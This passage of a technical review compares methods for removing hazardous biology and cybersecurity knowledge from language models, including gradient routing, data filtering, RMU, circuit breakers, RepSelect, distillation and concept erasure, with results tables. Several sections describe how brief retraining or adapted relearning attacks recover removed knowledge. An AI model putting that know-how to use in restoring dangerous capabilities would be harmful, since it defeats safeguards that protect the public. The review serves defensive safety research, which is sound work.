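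In their main experiment, the model had 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The rules for each batch of training text depended on its label:

- For a virology batch, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from it, and the core and other shared weights learn from half of such batches, chosen at random. The same applies to the other three subjects.
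- For a general batch, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.

Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights learned from the special topics in a small model trained on children's stories. When the shared weights never learned from those topics, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on topics whose module was off. When they always did, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Sharing therefore improved general performance but also left the model better at the topics it was supposed to lose. The researchers chose a value in between, but no setting gave both the best general performance and the most complete removal.

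They compared GRAM with data filtering, with low-rank adapters, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. These are the compute ratios for the children's stories:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
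| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The 800-million-weight model gave a similar result. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed, while fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect. Filtering required five training runs to produce five combinations of subjects, and GRAM required one. In a few sample sentences examined token by token, switching off a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words, such as "viral" and "latency" in a sentence about herpes, and left ordinary words almost unaffected.

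### Why low-rank adapters did about as well

A low-rank adapter is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves a layer's matrix of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

new W = W + B · A

In the 800-million-weight model, W was a matrix with 6,400 rows and 1,600 columns, so it had 10.2 million weights. B had 128 columns and A had 128 rows, so together they had about 1 million weights.

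Roland and colleagues first trained a model on general text alone, then froze it and trained a separate adapter for each subject. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that subject, so with perfect labels this must remove the subject about as well as filtering does. Adapters may learn a subject less well, however, because they have so few weights. They had enough in this experiment, where each subject had only about 40 million tokens and training was short. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions favoured the adapters and that longer training might not.

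In models with 100 million weights, GRAM gave much the same results with adapters as with its usual modules, and the two-stage method gave much the same results with modules as with its usual adapters. The difference between the methods is when and how each introduces the subject during training.

The adapters did worse than GRAM in two tests. In one, the researchers switched on all four adapters together, and performance dropped in every subject. GRAM scored as high in virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. It had never trained with all its modules on, and the researchers can't yet explain why they combine so well. Combining modules matters to a developer who wants to give different users different combinations of subjects.

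In the other test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million weights. They treated the unlabelled text as general text for filtering and adapters. For GRAM, they switched on every module and let all the weights learn from it. The average compute ratio on the four removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other methods. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

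This is the best evidence so far that absorption works on realistic subjects. A ratio of 0.60 is still far from complete removal, though much of the remaining ability may be general knowledge of language. The researchers also had to shrink each GRAM module to about an eighth of its usual relative size to get good results. The missing labels were again random, and in their summary Roland and colleagues list labelling errors that depend on the content of the text as a question for future research.

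### Larger models and later training

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. On the removed subjects, larger models with filtering, GRAM or adapters fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. The researchers suggest that a small model's skill in a specialist subject is mostly general skill with language, which removal leaves intact, while a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

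Larger models also seemed to resist relearning better, but this was partly because the test was much easier for them to pass. The relearning budget was fixed at about 0.5 million tokens, which was about 22% of the original text on each subject for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest.

The largest GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology, the subject it was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined small batches of text into a single update. In the smaller GRAM models, their procedure weakened what the modules learned, so they compensated by showing the models text on the special subjects three or four times as often. They corrected the procedure for the largest model but kept the extra repetition. A test at 200 million weights supports this explanation, because the correction alone raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11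 and left the score on removed subjects almost unchanged. The anomaly therefore casts little doubt on the removal, but the largest model was not a clean test of the trend. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at that size.

Nobody knows whether the separation between the core and the modules would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training could strengthen the separation or blur it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model has one adapter to keep and another to delete. When the researchers detect unintended behaviour, they let only the adapter they will delete learn from it, and they double its update to make up for freezing the other. The method extends routing to tendencies that arise in later training,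 but it doesn't settle what such training would do to knowledge that GRAM had already put in a module.

The main results for both methods measure loss rather than performance on real tasks. A user could also put the missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It adds that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Routing lets a developer choose which part of a model learns from a text, but a fact needed for both vaccine research and weapons work still has to go in either the core or a module.

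### The debate between routing and filtering

Nardo (2025) argues for routing in an online essay, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. One argument is absorption, the idea that once a model has dangerous knowledge in a reserved place, training does little to store it again elsewhere. Nardo adds that the reserved part has to be large enough, and the Wikipedia experiment suggests that this is a real constraint. Even before Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights, their model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 15% of the training. Looser rules and a larger reserved part raised this to 70%, but the model then kept more biology after the deletion, with a ratio of 0.12 instead of 0.01.

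Nardo also argues that developers could weaken a module gradually and watch how the model's behaviour changes, which might reveal when the model is using dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues have since shown that turning a module up from 0 to 1 gradually restores the model's knowledge of that module's subject and leaves its general performance unchanged. They did not test whether such adjustments help to monitor a model.

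In a reply to the essay, Sanderson argued that leading developers care most about performance, where filtering has the advantage, and that there was better evidence that filtered models resist relearning. Sanderson still saw routing as useful because it is practical in many cases where thorough filtering is not. The later experiments resolve the concern about relearning, at least for small models, but only partly resolve the one about performance. GRAM came close to an ordinary model on general text, but in the Wikipedia experiment both filtered models were clearly better at general subjects than the model with selective gradient masking, for the same amount of computation.

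In another reply to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a commenter objected that gradients flowing back through the reserved weights could teach the same knowledge to earlier layers, and put the chance of significant leakage at about 63%. Selective gradient masking prevents this for labelled text by freezing the general weights in every layer. Unlabelled text can still change those weights, and the 0.5–2% leakage in the language experiment directly measures how much they learn from it. The objection applies more strongly to GRAM, which deliberately lets shared weights learn from some labelled text.

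Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make an effective filter by removing more text. If such a filter catches nearly all the dangerous text, routing has little left to absorb, which also weakens the case for it. However, Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, while Shilov and colleagues compared routing only with filters that remove whole articles, and Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets. Nobody has yet compared routing with token filtering on the same data, which would be the fairest test of whether routing is worth its extra complexity.

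## Editing the weights of a trained model

When a developer finds a dangerous capability in a finished model, editing its weights takes far less compute than pretraining again with a filter or routing. Early methods pushed the model away from the dangerous knowledge and relied on a retain set to limit the damage to other skills. More recent methods are designed to make edits that do little damage in the first place.

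### RMU

Li and colleagues published RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, in 2024 together with the WMDP test. It fine-tunes the model to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = forget term + α · retain term

forget term = average of ‖new activations − c · u‖² over tokens of hazardous text

retain term = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² over tokens of harmless text

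The double bars stand for the distance between two points in activation space, measured at one chosen layer. The letter u is a fixed random direction of length 1, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The forget term is smallest when every hazardous token produces the same point, c · u, which carries no information about the text. The retain term grows with any change to the activations on harmless text, and α sets how much that change counts. For a model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200. They changed only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

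The random direction seems to matter less than the length of the activations. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but tests showed that it worked by making the activations longer, and later layers process long activations poorly. RMU leaves the later layers unchanged, and Li and colleagues concede that it may hide knowledge more than remove it.

They measured the damage to neighbouring subjects with parts of the MMLU exam. These are the scores before and after RMU in three models:

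| Exam | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
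| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |

The first two models' virology scores fell to about the level of guessing, while college biology scores fell by no more than five points. RMU separated virology from the rest of biology much better than it separated dangerous from harmless virology.

Removing a harmless subject also damaged related knowledge. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law from the 7-billion-weight model, its score on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Its score on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

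RMU also transfers poorly between models. Atil and colleagues tried it on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and scored each by multiplying the hazardous knowledge lost by the general knowledge kept, after correcting both for guessing. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B but by no more than 0.01 on the other three. Their own version compares only the direction of activations, not their length, and adjusts α during training. It did better than RMU on three of the models but scored zero on Llama-3.1-8B, which under their formula means that general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing. If length is what makes RMU effective, it is odd that a loss that ignores length works at all. Perhaps almost any large disturbance of the activations is enough.

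### Negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent raises a loss that has no upper limit, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, and eventually the model produces nonsense. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, adapted a method that developers use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. In unlearning there is only the rejected answer, so they dropped the term for the preferred one. The result is

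NPO loss = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss can't go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound for the method's stability.

The slope of the loss shows how this works. Compared with gradient ascent, the pressure to make the answer still less likely is

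pressure = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the pressure starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent. It drops to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that as β approaches zero, the pressure stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

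Negative preference optimization limits the total damage that training can do, but its formula doesn't distinguish knowledge used only for the unwanted answer from knowledge used for many answers. Developers usually add a retain loss to make this distinction, as in RMU.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed at harmful answers instead of hazardous facts. Their method also disturbs activations, but instead of choosing a random target it makes the new activations on harmful text perpendicular to the old ones:

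forget term = max(0, cosine similarity between new and original activations)

The forget term stops at zero because activations unrelated to the originals are already useless for continuing the harmful answer. A retain term penalises changes on ordinary conversations. Training starts with all the weight on the forget term and gradually shifts weight to the retain term until the two are equal.

The researchers tested the models with a range of attacks that manipulated the prompt or the activations, but none that retrained the weights. Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests 38.1% of the time on average before the treatment and 3.8% after it. Its score on a conversation test fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on a set of general exams fell only from 68.8 to 68.3. This is good selectivity, and it fits the evidence that harmful tendencies are easier to separate from useful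 skills than knowledge is.

Brief retraining restores much of what this generation of methods removes. Deeb and Roger (2024) used it to recover at least 88% of the original accuracy after unlearning with RMU and two other methods (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*).

### Masking updates that would do damage

The 2024 methods let the forget term damage shared knowledge and use the retain term to repair it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, argue that repair is a bad bargain, because long pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values and getting them back there takes a lot of computation. MUDMAN, published in June 2025, tries to avoid the damage with a simple rule for each weight:

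- If the change that helps forgetting has the same sign as the change that would improve the retain loss, apply it.
- If the signs differ, leave the weight alone.

Suppose forgetting requires changes of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 to three weights, while improving performance on the retain set requires +0.1, +0.4 and −0.2. Only the first weight changes, because it is the only one where the signs match. For small enough steps, every change this rule allows should also slightly improve the retain loss. One batch of retain text gives a noisy estimate of the retain signs, so the method uses a running average over many batches.

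MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model on the forget set, as an attacker would, and works out the unlearning updates from that copy. The idea is that suppressed knowledge hardly affects the model's output, so the gradient can't be used to locate it until training has made it active again. MUDMAN then rescales each update to a constant size, because the updates otherwise shrink as training goes on.

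The researchers tested MUDMAN on models with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion weights. They removed either the ability to write Python or knowledge of molecular biology, then measured how much of it remained after retraining. MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also simulates an attacker's retraining, although the researchers left out TAR's first stage to simplify the comparison. Masking accounted for most of the gain.

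These experiments give little evidence about whether closely related skills survive. In the biology test, the forget set covered a whole field and the retain set was everything else in a large text collection. The researchers rejected any run in which the general exam score fell by more than one point, but they had removed the biology and health questions from that exam. The rule for individual weights was also a weak safeguard in the later experiment with Paris and Madrid.

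### Removing common directions from the update

That experiment led Sondej and Yang to work with directions in activation space instead of single weights. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (September 2025), relies on how the change to a weight matrix is computed. Each token contributes two lists of numbers, the activations entering the layer and the gradients coming back to its output. If either list mostly reflects something general, the change will damage general skills.

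The method assumes that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to the fact being removed. It finds the strongest directions in the activations and in the gradients. It subtracts the average and about two dozen of these directions from the activations, and does much the same to the gradients. It then multiplies the resulting activations and gradients to get the change in weights.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers stopped the edit when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, gradient ascent with a retain set and circuit breakers lowered the hazardous exam score by at most one percentage point, so the researchers allowed these methods a rise of 3%. Even so, after retraining on other facts from the same field, the new method's score reduction was 80 times that of the best alternative in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. These ratios exaggerate the difference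 because the alternative achieved almost nothing, but the new method clearly did better with much less damage.

The choice of loss function affected which abilities the model lost. Lowering the model's score for the correct next token stopped it from recalling an answer, but it could still recognise it in a list of options. Disturbing the output of the feed-forward layers removed both abilities. Someone who tests only free recall could therefore mistake the first result for complete removal.

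### How RepSelect works

Sondej and colleagues developed the idea further in RepSelect (2026). Instead of deleting the common directions, it damps them in proportion to their strength. One run has four steps:

1. Train a small temporary adapter on the forget set so that the model shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour openly.
2. With the adapter on, go through the forget set once and add up the changes to each feed-forward matrix that would make the unwanted text less likely, without applying them.
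3. Find the 512 strongest directions in the total and damp each one.
4. Apply the result as a single update and discard the adapter.

The damping rule for direction i is

new component = old component × (λ_min / λ_i)

where λ_i is the direction's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps 5% of its component, and one twice as strong keeps half. The weakest keeps all of it, as do all the directions outside the 512. The method applies the rule to both the rows and the columns of the matrix, which correspond to the incoming activations and the outgoing gradients.

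A short calculation shows why damping makes sense. Suppose a change of size d along some direction produces g · d of forgetting and does v · d² of damage on harmless text, where g is the forgetting per unit of change and v is how much the activations on harmless text vary along that direction. For a fixed total amount of damage, forgetting is greatest when each change is proportional to g / v. If two directions have the same g but v is 100 times as large for the first, the change along the first should be a hundredth of the change along the second.

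By that argument, the method should take its directions from harmless text and divide by variance, which is roughly λ². In their main experiments, Sondej and colleagues instead took the directions from the forget set and divided by λ. They later found that using harmless text and variance works better, and now recommend it. This suggests that RepSelect works mainly because it puts the edit where harmless text varies least. That explanation doesn't require the weak directions to be specific to dangerous facts, which their measurements hadn't shown.

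Going through the data several times made the model forget more at first, but the forgetting was easier to reverse. A single update worked about as well overall and took 5 to 20 minutes.

### How well RepSelect works

The researchers tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 15.7 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. They used five datasets, three for knowledge and two for tendencies:

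| What the model should lose | Examples for unlearning | Examples for relearning | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 567 | 282 | 95 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 894 | 447 | 149 |
| Facts about real individuals | 801 | 400 | 164 |
| Encouraging animal abuse | 371 | 371 | 128 |
| Flattering the user | 250 | 250 | 200 |

For biology and cybersecurity, the 282 relearning sentences cover 94 facts, with three sentences per fact. The researchers trained the model on these sentences for ten passes, then tested it on other facts it was supposed to have lost. If it could state those facts, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

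To limit disruption equally across methods, training stopped once the model's predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages had moved more than 0.01 from the original ones, on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

Sondej and colleagues measured how much lower the average probability of each token in the unwanted answers was after relearning than in the untreated model. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's drop was 4 to 40 times (median 10) that of the best of five other methods, including RMU and negative preference optimization. General exam scores stayed within 1–2% of the original model's.

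The probabilities themselves are more informative than the ratios. For hazardous biology in Llama, the probability per token was 0.017 after RepSelect and rose to at most 0.033 during ordinary relearning. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and adapted the relearning to it reached only 0.023. On animal abuse, the reduction that remained after relearning could be as small as 13%. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds over a 50-token answer, since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001. However, that calculation applies only to one exact wording, and a model that is less likely to produce one abusive answer may simply produce another of the many possible ones.

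Three features of these tests make the results harder to interpret:

- **The relearning sets are small.** At 30 tokens a sentence, 282 sentences come to about 8,500 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to test filtered models.
- **The disruption limit uses general text.** Wikipedia passages and a 57-subject exam average could both hide a large loss in virology, as they did with RMU. The retain set did consist of ordinary biology pages, which should help, but a low average change isn't evidence about vaccine research.
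- **One of the scores is suspiciously low.** When Llama saw five example questions before each biology question, its accuracy was 0.001 after RepSelect, compared with 0.517 for the untreated model. A model that lacked the knowledge but still picked one of four options would score about 0.25. A score near zero suggests that the edit also disrupted the way the model answers such questions.

### Protecting the directions that harmless questions use

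Ronchetti approaches the problem from the other side in Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (October 2026). Instead of looking for directions that are safe to change, the method first records the ones that must not change. It runs the model on 2,076 harmless questions, each matched to a hazardous question on a similar subject, and finds the directions that hold 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, the protection is

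P = I − V · Vᵀ

new W = W + ΔW · P

W is the layer's matrix of weights, ΔW is the unlearning change, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. Multiplying activations by P removes any part along the protected directions. If activations h lie entirely within those directions, P · h is zero, so the edited layer gives exactly the same output as before.

Ronchetti tried two ways of choosing the change. One trains an adapter to raise the loss on hazardous text about cybersecurity. The other needs no training and subtracts the layer's response to the strongest directions in that text. Both edit the attention part of the last quarter of the layers. These are the results for the trained version:

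| Model | Harmful requests answered | Hazardous cybersecurity exam | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Qwen refused harmful requests much more often after the training but kept almost all the knowledge the exam tests. SmolLM, which had hardly ever refused before, did not start refusing. Ronchetti concludes that the training mainly strengthens a tendency to refuse that some models already have. Granite lost knowledge of cybersecurity, but its general score fell by twice as many points as its cybersecurity score.

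The version without training was weaker. On Gemma, it lowered the cybersecurity score only from 41.1% to 39.1%, and the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 30.6% to 40.9%.

The reason is that the guarantee covers only harmless text. Any activations can be split into a part inside the protected directions and a part outside, and the edit can change only the model's response to the outside part:

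new output = old output + ΔW · (outside part)

The guarantee also applies to hazardous text, so it protects hazardous knowledge too if that text mostly uses the protected directions, like the tilted line in the earlier example. A developer can protect fewer directions to expose more of that knowledge to the edit, but this exposes more useful knowledge as well. When Ronchetti protected 90% of the variation in Gemma instead of 95%, the version without training lowered the cybersecurity score to 35.0%, but the general score fell to 49.6%. Protecting 99% kept the general score at 56.5% and the cybersecurity score at 40.1%.

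Even the protection for harmless text is incomplete. The 95% refers to squared length, so the unprotected part can still have about 22% of the activations' typical length (√0.05 ≈ 0.22), and a large enough change to the weights will noticeably alter the output. The protection also depends on future questions resembling the 2,076 used to find the directions. A mismatch may be why Granite's general score fell so far.

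Ronchetti reports that the trained version preserved "100% accuracy" on harmless questions in two of the models, but this figure measures how often the model agreed to answer, not whether its answers were right. An adapter trained without protection also showed no loss on this measure, so the measure can't show what the protection achieved. Retraining for 100 steps didn't raise Qwen's cybersecurity score, but the score had fallen by only about one point, so there was little to recover.

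### Copying the edited model into a new one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to make a smaller, cheaper copy of a large model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to make unlearning harder to reverse.

Researchers first tested the best result that training on outputs could achieve. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they retrained both on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only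 model. The pattern was the same when they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction.

The former bilingual model and the third model had different weights, but they behaved almost identically before retraining, so no test of their answers would have distinguished them. The bilingual model could stop producing Korean through a small adjustment that left most of its knowledge of the language in place. The third model, a student that started with random weights, had no knowledge of Korean and could not learn it from outputs that contained no Korean.

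An English-only teacher isn't available in practice, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had been through ordinary unlearning. Distilling this model into a randomly initialized student made the removal much more durable, in some cases nearly as durable as if the developer had filtered the data perfectly.

But training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. The researchers therefore tried a partial version, called UNDO, in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

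student's starting weights = (1 − α) · teacher's weights + α · β · random noise

With α = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and with α = β = 1 its weights are completely random. More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining took, and the developer needed to label only 0.01% of the training data.

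The results on dangerous knowledge were weaker. With the WMDP subjects in Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning, but the general exam score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A developer with enough computation to distill more might get better results.

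Distillation also can't make a removal more selective. A student that imitates a teacher with no knowledge of virology can't learn virology unless the developer adds it from another source. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, the unlearning method that Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM. Distilling the RMU model also gave a less durable result. Distillation makes most sense for a developer who already has a selective edit and was going to distil the model anyway.

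### Whether removal after training can last

Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model on outputs is probably not enough for lasting removal. Sondej and colleagues answer that editing a trained model can be enough if the edit avoids the directions that an attacker's retraining would change. Both could be right, because the experiment with Korean did not test edits like those RepSelect makes. The experiment shows that correct outputs don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, since many settings of the weights give the same outputs and ordinary training settles on one near the original weights. RepSelect also starts from a loss on outputs, but it alters the resulting update before applying it.

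RepSelect's results for hazardous biology are good evidence against the strongest pessimistic claim, that low-compute edits to a finished model can only suppress knowledge. If Llama still had the tested facts in an accessible form, it should have started to produce them after relearning, even though the relearning text didn't contain them. Models edited with the older methods did so, but Llama's probability for those facts stayed around 3%.

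These results are much weaker evidence that an edited model would withstand a determined attacker. Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with other unlearning methods, but not with a model that had never learned the facts, which was the standard Lee and colleagues used. Filtered models have also resisted training on tens of thousands of times more text than was used to test RepSelect. A larger test of RepSelect would have to distinguish the return of knowledge that was still in the weights from the learning of facts from the new text, which no method can prevent.

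Scale is another problem. The biology experiment removed 189 facts, and Sondej and Yang expect that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean removing orders of magnitude more. They also note that the existing texts for this purpose are mostly harmless material. Each edit causes some of the disruption the method permits, and nobody yet knows whether the disruption from thousands of edits would overlap or add up. Barez and colleagues warned that a model might also reconstruct some of the missing facts from the biology it retains.

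RMU and circuit breakers both looked stronger in their developers' experiments than in later ones by other teams, so outside tests of RepSelect deserve more weight than its developers' figures. For a finished model whose weights are about to become public, RepSelect still looks like the best of the methods that need little compute, at least for removing a limited list of facts. If the developer can afford to pretrain again, the evidence for filtering the pretraining data is stronger.

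## Acting on internal representations while the model runs

A developer can also change a model's activations each time it answers, without changing its weights, so the change can depend on the request. This suppresses the dangerous knowledge without removing it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the intervention. These methods therefore make sense mainly for models that the developer hosts.

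### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Linear concept erasure starts from texts with labels, such as dangerous and harmless, and changes the activations so that a linear classifier can't tell the labels apart. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that such a classifier fails exactly when the average activations are the same for every label. They also derived the smallest change that achieves this:

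new x = x − W⁺ · P · W · (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, and μ is its average over all the texts. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the directions in which the average activations differ between labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula therefore subtracts the part of the activations that correlates with the label.

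Suppose a layer has only two activations. The dangerous texts all lie at (3, 1), while half of the harmless ones lie at (1, −1) and half at (1, 3). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), which differ only in the first number. If there are equal numbers of dangerous and harmless texts, LEACE sets the first number to 2 for all of them. Both averages are now (2, 1), so a linear classifier trained in the usual way does no better than one that always gives the same answer. But the dangerous texts are still the only ones whose second number is 1, and a nonlinear classifier can learn that.

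The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the texts used to calculate the formula. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

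The LEACE paper tested the method by erasing information about grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several models. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | Grammatical categories erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
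| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the damage came from removing something the models used. Pythia-12B ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context. But grammatical categories matter in every sentence, and the researchers did not try to erase anything as narrow as virology.

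LEACE has no strength setting, so the developer mainly chooses which concept to erase and from which layers. In BERT, an older language model, erasing grammatical categories from one layer at a time did little damage up to layer 8 and the most in layer 11. But previous research found that linear classifiers detect those categories best in earlier layers. A developer who picks the layer where a dangerous concept is easiest to detect may therefore miss the layer where the model relies on it.

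### Why erasure removes correlated information

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the concept to hide is correlated with something useful. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but it wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, and in the paper's data about 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

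Suppose a linear classifier's score is higher by d when the lung has collapsed. Then the average scores of images with and without a tube differ by

0.88d − 0.11d = 0.77d

LEACE requires this difference to be zero. One way to do that is to subtract 0.77d from the score of every image with a tube. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only 0.23d above a healthy lung without one, even though the disease is just as visible on the X-ray.

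The real images showed the same effect. He and colleagues measured how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen image with a collapsed lung higher than one without, where 50% is chance. LEACE lowered this from 91% to 73% for a linear classifier, but only from 92% to 90% for a small neural network, which is nonlinear. But attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis 77% of the time, down from 87% before the erasure.

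The researchers proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods when the concept and the useful label are correlated. If a linear method keeps any linear information about the diagnosis, it can't hide the tube both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore changed the goal and erased only the differences within each diagnosis. The linear classifier recovered to 87%, and attackers did no better than they had against LEACE. Ordinary LEACE did much less damage on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated.

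These experiments used image models, but the algebra applies to any activations. If a developer compares texts on dangerous virology with texts on sport and history, the difference between their average activations will include virology in general, and erasing it will remove some of what a vaccine researcher needs.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit that also covers nonlinear methods:

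information kept ≤ H(X | A)

H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about the original representation X once the concept A is known. With four equally likely texts, two dangerous and two harmless, it takes two bits to identify a text. Knowing whether it is dangerous leaves one bit of uncertainty, so perfect erasure can keep at most one bit. By this measure, erasing a yes-or-no concept never has to remove more than one bit, but a useful skill that depends on that same bit is lost completely. Real methods also tend to fall short of the limit. In the paper's tests on artificial data, LEACE kept most of the information but let the concept leak, while two nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost much of the other information.

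A simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) suggests that when a concept is erased, the loss of useful information can be limited to what is entangled with that concept. A representation held three useful quantities, and the researchers gradually tied one more closely to the erased concept. That quantity became harder to recover, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

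For models that generate images, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) gives a lower bound on the damage to neighbouring concepts:

damage ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

Here κ measures how entangled the concepts are, L is a constant, and ε is zero when the erasure is perfect. Whenever κ is above zero, perfect erasure must do some damage. The results of thirteen existing methods were consistent with the bound. Nobody has measured κ for dangerous and useful biology in a language model, so the minimum damage could be serious or negligible.

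### Steering and its side effects

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it:

new activations = old activations + α · v

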